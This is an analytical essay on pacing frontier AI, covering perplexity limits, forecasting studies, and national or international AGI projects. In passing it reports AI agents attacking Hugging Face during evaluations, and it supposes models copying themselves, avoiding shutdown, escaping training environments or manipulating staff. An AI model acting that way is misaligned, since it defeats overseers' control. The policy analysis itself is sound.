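The effect would be smaller in practice because researchers can keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how quickly AI might improve once it automates research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new generation of models, but they fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.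 The figures depend on a forecasting model that could be badly wrong. The claim that researchers could keep working with the previous model is easier to accept, since the best model already in use is usually only slightly worse than the new one.

Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop, writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he can "hardly find words" for how inadequate a 14-day wait is. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would delay development by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

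A racer would have the opposite complaint about the legal version. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the AI industry, notes Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese companies did not wait, a delay of 126 days would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead. The 14-day version would mean a delay of about five weeks, which a racer might tolerate, especially if every American competitor faced the same delay.

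The wait ends on a fixed date, regardless of what anyone has learned by then. This makes it more acceptable to a racer, who can plan around it and doesn't need an official's permission to resume. A halter would object to the fixed date because a company could spend the whole wait finding problems and then start using the model anyway. Under the legal version, the wait would apply to models "significantly more capable" than their predecessors, so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

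Amodei's fifth principle for legislation would add a stop that does not expire on a fixed date. In September he suggested either limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that reach capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers blocking models, because this rewards companies for making them safer and not just for going slowly. A qualified agency would decide whether to block a model, and it could stop training as well as release, even without imminent danger. Parekh describes this as close to a licence to train.

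A halter could support giving an agency that power and still expect to dislike how the agency used it. The effect of the threshold would depend on what the agency counted as a matching gain in safety. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, today's methods could not produce enough evidence to satisfy a strict agency, and the threshold would work as a halt. A lenient agency that accepted good test results would let nearly everything through. A racer might live with the lenient agency, but would have to trust every later administration not to replace it with a strict one.

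Individual states might also set their own thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. A racer who had won a generous federal threshold might then face a stricter one in California.

### Perplexity as a common limit

OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which companies already measure in their own research. In November its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. He published OpenAI's figures even though they would give competitors a clearer idea of its progress.

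A language model first learns through pretraining, in which it predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model text it has not seen and look at the probability it assigned to each token that came next. If it gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A model that predicted every token perfectly would have a perplexity of 1.

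Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 0 for perfect prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model.

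A limit on perplexity would not go out of date in the way that FLOP thresholds do, because a better pretraining method lowers a model's perplexity even if it uses no more compute. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural measure to set limits around.

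Knowing where to set the limits is harder. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A company that stopped at 0.70 on that scale would therefore be relying on a guess about what happens at 0.69.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and limiting it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't include. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems and receives rewards for doing them well.

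OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's point about what loss fails to measure. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason, so a limit on loss would hardly have reflected it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much a limit could slow progress. It compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held at the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once a cap gave companies a reason to concentrate on other ways to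 improve their models. If they did, as Kaplan expects, progress under the cap could be faster than Ivanov estimates.

A company could game the limit by leaving some computer code out of pretraining, so that its loss on code stayed high, and teaching the model to program afterwards. Companies would also be hard to compare, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. Other companies don't have that code, and if OpenAI gave it to them as a common test, someone would have to make sure they didn't train on it.

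Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a policy based on the measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls continued progress imperative but argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before exceeding each limit. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as people became more confident in the safeguards and as human abilities grew.

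This is a trigger threshold with two of its four parts mostly unspecified. The quantity is perplexity, possibly with other measures, and the consequence is that a company waits until its safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI has not set the levels, and Parekh observes that the plan gives governments no role and proposes no means of enforcement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks the plan is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, which it did not have to do. But a company that certifies its own safeguards can also decide when to end its pause.

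A racer could accept OpenAI's version because each limit is temporary and American companies would control it. The agreement would become harder to maintain when a Chinese laboratory that had never published its loss appeared to have passed the limit. A halter would accept the limit only if someone other than the companies could refuse to raise it. When a company reached the limit and presented its safeguards, the halter would ask for proof that the safeguards would work on a model more capable than any yet tested, and the racer would ask how long that proof would take.

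## Whether the camps disagree about facts or about aims

A halter who asks for proof that a safeguard will work and a racer who asks how long the proof will take may disagree about how hard it is to make a more capable model safe, which is a question of fact. Or they may agree about that and disagree about how much risk is worth taking. The case for postponing the conflict is much stronger if they disagree about facts, because shared evaluations produce evidence, and a few years of testing might bring the camps together before anyone has to use a power to stop training. If they disagree about aims, they would still choose differently after learning more from better tests.

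To tell whether two people disagree about facts or aims, we can suppose that they accept the same forecasts, including forecasts of what each policy would lead to. Their dispute was factual if they would then choose the same policy, and at least partly about aims if they would still choose different ones.

A factual dispute also has to be one that evidence can resolve in time. Two people who disagree about whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 disagree about a fact, but the answer will come too late to help them.

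### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the participants, who were eleven skeptics and eleven people concerned about the risk. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting events, and two were domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

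For eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum and held regular video calls in pairs, where each person had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median estimate | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
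| AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction, a halved population or very low well-being because of AI, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap hardly closed, and the arguments may have had little to do with the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Doing the reading did not change the views of the skeptics in the collaboration. It might have been expected to, because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those least familiar with AI safety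 ideas were also the least worried.

The groups disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These are all questions of fact, but broader assumptions lay behind them. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents.

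The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, an average of 5% across both possible answers. A frightening result would move a skeptic more, but in their example of a fairly informative question, bad news raises a skeptic's estimate from 1% to only 3.4%.

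This should discourage anyone who expects shared evaluations to settle the argument, because the crux was itself an evaluation. The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. A testing programme that answered only one group's questions might not change the other's views.

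The study, later published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), was small, and its organizers chose participants because they disagreed. It also left out much of the present dispute. The skeptics were not racers, and the central question was how likely a catastrophe was, not whether to risk one to stay ahead of China.

### Forecasts and arguments since 2023

Events seem to have changed forecasters' views more than arguments did. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In 2025 and again nine months later, it asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from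 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

Experts' views may shift further. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, and people who are unsure have less to retract if they change their minds.

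People can agree that AI is important but disagree about whether it is dangerous. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then, so both groups had underestimated it, the superforecasters by more. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Errors about the speed of progress are therefore little evidence of who is right about extinction.

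The speed of AI progress affects how much danger people expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Good measurements of the speed of progress could therefore change some people's estimates of the danger about fivefold without changing their values.

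*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) tried to measure how much of the argument concerns values. It used several AI models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into individual premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and only 11% values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

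This supports the hopeful view, but it probably understates how much aims matter in policy, because most of these guests were arguing about how dangerous AI is rather than what to give up to make it safer. When Koçak and colleagues compared Altman's and the investor Ray Dalio's views on whether job losses called for urgent government action, they found that two of the four root disagreements were about values.

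### Common ground between two opposed forecasts

In 2025 two teams published forecasts that contradict each other. *AI 2027*, whose writers include Lifland, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon transforms the world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, as with electricity. That July, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the near future and were surprised not to find one. In November the teams published eleven points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

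They agreed that AI would probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. None of them expected before 2029 "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top human workers can. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, it would not be a normal technology.

They also agreed on policy. They wrote that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They said independent auditors should test frontier models during and after training, governments need more technical expertise, and officials should watch for any company secretly using AI to make very rapid progress. The list doesn't include limits on training runs, chip controls or rules about open weights. The two teams agreed on using evaluations to gather information, the use that divides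 the camps least.

The long-term questions remain open. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need a slow process of learning from the real world, while the *AI 2027* team thinks companies could reach it by automating their own research. The two sides also disagree about whether people could control such a system without solving alignment.

One of their shared forecasts has already failed, at least for mathematics. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by 2026 models were producing groundbreaking mathematical results. Lindblom's warning about common ignorance applies here, since two rival teams can agree because they share a mistake.

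The statement quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's acknowledgement that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which provides one useful test. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is some evidence that AI is moving in that direction. But Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI has sped up research without yet taking it over.

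The teams also promised to keep working on measurements that could distinguish between their two futures. The related paper *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) introduced CRUX, a programme of real-world tests. In the first, an AI agent built an iPhone app, filled in Apple's forms and got the app through review. Tests like this address a central factual dispute between the teams, which is how far high benchmark scores carry over to ordinary work.

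Other parts of their dispute are harder to test. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Four are about facts, such as the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The other two are that governments should give low priority to "speculative" risks and should not prepare for risks that are too far off. Both depend partly on how much someone is willing to give up now to avoid a disaster that may never happen.

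### Amodei's change of view

Amodei's position has changed with events more clearly than anyone else's in the debate. He writes that when people proposed a pause in 2023, the question was always what they would do with the extra time. Slowing down to study the alignment of the weak models of the time seemed to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, describes a June 2026 report in which Anthropic said that slowing down, if it could be done effectively, would "likely be a good thing". Goldstein agreed with the warning but pointed out that the report never mentioned China, perhaps the greatest obstacle to slowing down.

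By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. He cited faster progress since about the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had carried out during the company's cybersecurity evaluations. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Platformer reports that OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the attack for six days, and that they wrote a 91-page report.

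Amodei's aims hardly changed. He still wants AI to cure diseases and the United States to keep its lead, but he now thinks both require more time for safety work. This is the best evidence that postponement can work, because people who wanted testing for various reasons helped produce facts that led a leading figure to change the policy he supports. However, those facts came from an accident during a test rather than from its intended result.

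Others drew different conclusions from the same months. Karpf notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Sacks saw a growing panic. Karpf and Albergotti could be right about what Anthropic stood to gain, and Amodei could also be right about the danger. Evaluating a model cannot settle a question about a company's incentives.

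How much people should change their views also depends on what they believed before. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company noticed only after the attack. He thinks many people were right to become more alarmed, given their earlier beliefs about alignment and about how well companies supervised their models. Someone who already expected this sort of failure had less to learn from it.

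Evidence can even widen a disagreement between people who interpret it in the same way. Suppose two people agree that an incident is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If one began with a 1% estimate of catastrophe and the other with 25%, their estimates should rise to about 5% and 63%. The gap between them would grow from 24 percentage points to about 58.

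### Disagreements no test can settle

Suppose a halter and a racer agree on every forecast. Both think a pause would add 20 percentage points to the chance that China reaches superintelligence first, and that going ahead would add 5 points to the chance of losing control of AI (the numbers are invented). If those are the only stakes, a pause is better for anyone who thinks losing control would be more than four times as bad as China getting there first (20 ÷ 5). The two would therefore still disagree about pausing if the halter thought losing control was ten times as bad and the racer thought it was only twice as bad.

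Part of that comparison is a forecast of what the Chinese government would do with such power. The rest is a value judgement, such as whether permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction, and evaluating models cannot settle it.

Evidence could still lead the two of them to agree on what to do. The racer would also want to pause if going ahead added more than 10 percentage points to the risk of losing control, and the halter would go ahead if it added less than 2, so they disagree only when the added risk is between those figures. Shared tests can therefore end a policy dispute without changing anyone's aims, but only if the results are extreme enough, and early evidence of a new danger is often ambiguous.

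People also differ about how much risk is acceptable. One of the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. On that view, people can disagree widely about the odds and still support the same measure. Even the skeptics' final estimate of 0.12%, if it meant extinction, would imply an expected loss of nearly ten million lives out of eight billion.

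Delay also causes deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Researchers might estimate how many such deaths a year's pause would cause, but their estimate would not show how to weigh those deaths against a small risk to everyone.

Finally, the camps disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that a restriction needs stronger justification if it rests on anticipated harm, burdens companies that are not themselves misusing AI, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They do not rule out precaution, but they expect the government to justify it. The halt camp expects developers to show that a system is safe. If an evaluator reports that a new model would probably stay under its developer's control but cannot rule out that it would escape, Kapoor and Narayanan's standard favors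 releasing the model, while the halt camp's standard blocks its release.

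## Government-led AGI projects: who controls the shared measures

A government that built the most advanced AI itself would have to choose between those two standards for its own model. It would also control all three shared measures, since it would run the evaluations, own the chips and guard the weights. People who want to win the race and people who want to stop it have both proposed such a project. The usual aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking.

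### Plans to get there first

The best-known account of a government AGI project as part of a race is chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project". Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have one in some form by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without the army taking over the laboratories. Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

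Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is nearly enough to justify a government-led AGI project, because no private company could keep out Chinese intelligence. He also argues that a company's chief executive should not command superintelligence, just as one should not command the nuclear arsenal. Finally, in an argument similar to the pacing camp's, he says competing companies might rush through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety.

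The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, officially backed the idea in November 2024. MeriTalk reported that the commission's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding. The recommendation did not specify who could stop the work or on what grounds.

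Some supporters of a national project think it would be difficult. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, but also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

### Plans to get there safely, or not at all

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a laboratory that would be the only place in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Countries would join by treaty, perhaps with the United States and China championing it, and would ban large training runs everywhere else. The paper suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Two years later, Scher and colleagues chose the same limit for a ban that did not include such a laboratory.

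MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. It would slowly move on to more capable models if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify who would judge the proof, and they set aside whether governments would agree to the plan. In Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), work goes ahead once world leaders and AI experts determine that it would be safe.

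ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* begins with a phase meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase would build international institutions strong enough to keep that ban from collapsing, and the third would develop the science needed for powerful AI under human control. Although the plan includes an international laboratory called GUARD, the plan's main measure of success for the first two decades would be that nobody had built superintelligence.

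Other proposals are based on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, its founding convention rules out military work, and it publishes its results. A "CERN for AI" could copy the shared funding, but it couldn't publish everything and still guard its AI model. Proposals called "CERN for AI" can therefore be much closer to MAGIC than to CERN.

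Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, instead proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought points out that people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce, whereas the Manhattan Project was military and CERN is scientific. The United States would run the project day to day, and other members would have real influence over a few decisions. Forethought thinks this would be more feasible than an equal partnership and safer than a project run by the United States alone. It describes the series as work in progress on a line of research that it doesn't plan to continue.

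| Proposal | Members | Secrecy | Who may order a stop | Private laboratories | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The United States, then close democratic allies | Secure site, vetted and monitored staff | The government's chain of command | Merge and become contractors | Superintelligence before authoritarian states, with time for safety |
| The US-China commission | The United States | Left open | Left open | Receive contracts and funding | AGI before China |
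| MAGIC | Any country that signs, with fewer in the secret research | No internet connection, prison for leaks | The consortium, if it can't prove safety | Keep narrow AI, lose the frontier | Provably safe AI with shared benefits |
| *A Narrow Path* | International | Left to the institutions it would create | International institutions | Barred from building superintelligence | Twenty years without superintelligence, then AI under human control |
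| CERN as a model | States that share the cost | Little | The member states | Continue, unless a treaty bans them | Shared research |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States and partners | Enough to protect the model | Mostly the United States | Join or supply the project | AGI with less risk than under one country |

### The same building for either purpose

People who want to race to AGI and people who want to halt its development could approve of nearly everything in the same laboratory. Both want an isolated network, guards, background checks, and all the best chips and researchers in one place. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep a secret. A commenter on the forum LessWrong described the core idea of *A Narrow Path* as a variant of an "Intelligence Manhattan Project" with a ban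 on competitors.

The research could also serve either purpose. MAGIC's scientists might look for ways to get the same ability from a smaller, more predictable model. But the paper warns that applying these techniques to the largest existing models might make them far more powerful. A supporter of a halt could therefore fund ten years of careful safety research and leave a successor with the means to win a race.

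If a safety-minded government set up the laboratory and then lost an election, the new government could order a larger training run in its first week without hiring anyone or buying a chip, and the ban on outside work would prevent competitors from keeping up. A safety-minded government that inherited a laboratory built to beat China could pause a run just as easily in technical terms, but doing so would be harder politically, because the staff would have joined to beat China and voters would have paid for a victory.

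Clearances are an exception, because both versions need them but would clear different people. Many of the best AI researchers are Chinese nationals, whom an American race project would have strong reasons to exclude. MAGIC would want to include some of them, because China would be more likely to believe a halt was real if its own scientists could observe it.

The project also has supporters who belong to neither side. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to "oligarchs" while jobs and freedom are at stake. A left-wing government might take over the laboratories for that reason and then have to decide whether to race to build AGI, even though its voters had supported it because of wages.

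### Who could stop a training run

These projects would differ most clearly in their rules for stopping. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, works out such rules for a project run by the American government, without taking a position on whether such a project should exist.

Under these rules, a junior engineer who saw a half-trained model trying to break out of its training environment could demand an immediate halt. The halt would be carried out by a designated colleague who had had no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer might have to justify the halt in a report to the project's compliance and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, they would refer the matter to a board and a senior official within several more hours. The president could also order a halt, for example during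 a diplomatic crisis, but the board would have the final say on whether to resume.

The board would also vote before each new stage, such as starting a large training run or letting the model work inside the project, and the project could continue only if a supermajority agreed. Before the vote, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone could yet make a convincing case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

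The voting rule could settle much of the dispute between halters and racers. If a five-member board needed a two-thirds majority, or four votes, to continue, two doubters could keep the project stopped, whereas if it needed four votes to stop, two enthusiasts could keep it running. The appointment rules matter too. One model Hastings-Woodhouse suggests is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities, where no party may hold more than three of the five seats. With that limit and four votes needed to continue, members of the president's party could not restart a run by themselves.

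But the Department of Energy may reject that board's recommendations. An AGI board would need Congress to make its decisions binding, and a later Congress could take that power away. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to questions of technical safety and leave strategy to others, but acknowledges that fear of a rival might affect how much risk the board's members accept.

Aschenbrenner gives an example of a decision such a board might face. Some alignment tests look ambiguous, and the staff want to delay the next run by three months. Then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Whether the run proceeds could depend on who has the authority to decide. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the president would have to persuade the board that the run was safe, and the theft would have no bearing on that. In Aschenbrenner's version, the chain of command would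 weigh the two dangers together and could approve the run.

International versions could give that authority to foreigners. One note in Forethought's series proposes a convention that would apply once AI crossed defined capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for one month while it and other countries drafted treaties. A month is much less than the year or two that Amodei wants for safety work, but someone who favors racing might accept it. The pause would also give other governments a role before the most important decisions.

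### How the host department affects the result

The written rules would leave many choices to the body in charge. The Defense Department exists to defeat enemies, so its officials would compare a model with China's. It could also classify a worrying test result so that few people outside the project learned of it. The Commerce Department already houses the government's AI testing centre, but it also promotes American industry. An international agency would have to keep its members' trust, which would give it a reason to open the records to inspectors and to move slowly.

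The Department of Energy is harder to classify as civilian or military because it runs both civilian science laboratories and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that one of the department's laboratories, perhaps Sandia, develop ways to verify a treaty on AI. The department could therefore develop both the AGI model and the tools for verifying a ban on building one.

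Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians to lead the AGI project's board, and cites the Interim Committee, which advised the president on nuclear energy in 1945. Its members recognised that nuclear energy would have uses far beyond the military. Four physicists advised the committee, but they weren't full members and their advice wasn't binding. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project disagreed with their conclusion about using the bomb on Japan, but petitions did not change the decision. Experts who work on a project may have little influence if someone else controls what it produces.

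Civilian control doesn't guarantee restraint either. In 1947 a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the American nuclear programme from the army. The commission served presidents who wanted warheads, and by 1960 the country's stockpile had grown from about a dozen to more than 18,000. The choice of department probably matters most when the president and Congress haven't decided what they want.

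### Whether rivals would allow it

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object that China would not wait for an American project to succeed. If the project kept control of a superintelligence, China would be at America's mercy, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Either prospect gives China a reason to stop the project. A huge compound in the American desert would be easy to see by satellite and impossible to defend against hypersonic missiles. Putting it underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and might cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

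They expect sabotage to begin quietly. A foreign service might bribe an employee to corrupt the training data, or make chips fail slightly more often than usual. If that didn't work, it could attack the cooling system or a nearby power plant, and some leaders might eventually consider bombing the site. They think an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation, and they conclude that a plan to secure American dominance would make the country less safe.

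Hendrycks and colleagues classify a CERN for AI as a variant of the same "monopoly" strategy, though they direct most of this argument at the national version. The argument is weaker against MAGIC if China is a full member, since China would have little reason to sabotage a laboratory it helps run. It would apply again if China stayed out, or if Chinese officials suspected that the Americans had a second laboratory.

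A supporter of the national project can reasonably reply that private laboratories face the same danger. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. If China would sabotage a government project because it might produce superintelligence, it has nearly the same reason to sabotage OpenAI. A government could at least protect the site and negotiate about it. Aschenbrenner would also offer countries that gave up their own projects a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence against them.

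Still, official ownership would change how China sees the work. China can interpret a company's new model as an attempt to make money, but it could hardly interpret a programme "dedicated to racing" that way. Its leaders would also have to believe an American promise about a technology that might leave them unable to respond if the United States broke that promise. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticises the nuclear framing for misdirecting policy and argues that the government needs time and space to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. A project that announced a binding power to pause might worry China less, but only if China could check that the pause was real.

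### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones and finds that the usual arguments for merging projects are weaker than they look.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could slow the companies without a merger. Competition has some safety benefits, because companies examine one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

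A government-led project could lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that combining all the Western chips brings AGI forward by six months, but bureaucracy delays it by three. The lead would grow by three months, which the project could use for safety work. If the merger also prompted China to combine its own laboratories and speed up by four months, the lead would shrink by one month (6 − 3 − 4 = −1). Even with a longer lead, politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it harder to pause.

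Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more government help. It would also be a more tempting target. China would have the skill and a stronger motive to keep trying, while a less capable thief might fail. Merging projects is therefore more likely to keep models from terrorists than from China. This suits people who want to halt AI development better than it suits Aschenbrenner, whose case for the project depends on keeping China out.

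Forethought worries most about concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial need to sell its best systems. It would also be close to the White House. These conditions would make it easier for a few insiders to train the AI to secretly serve them, and in the worst case to use it to seize permanent control of the country. Congress could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but Forethought asks what would make the project obey once it had become so powerful.

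Its tentative verdict is that a merger would probably do more harm than good. It lists several ways in which it could be wrong:

- Governments might be unable to secure more than one project.
- Regulation might fail to slow competing companies.
- China might be unable to speed up much in response.
- Someone might design a single project with reliable limits on its power.
- Losing control of AI might be a much greater danger than a coup.

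The last possibility matters most to the halt camp. Forethought's researchers put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone in the halt camp with a much higher estimate could reply that every extra project is another chance to build an AI that nobody can control. They might also welcome the bureaucracy, since a project that took three months longer to do anything would be close to what the pacing camp wants.

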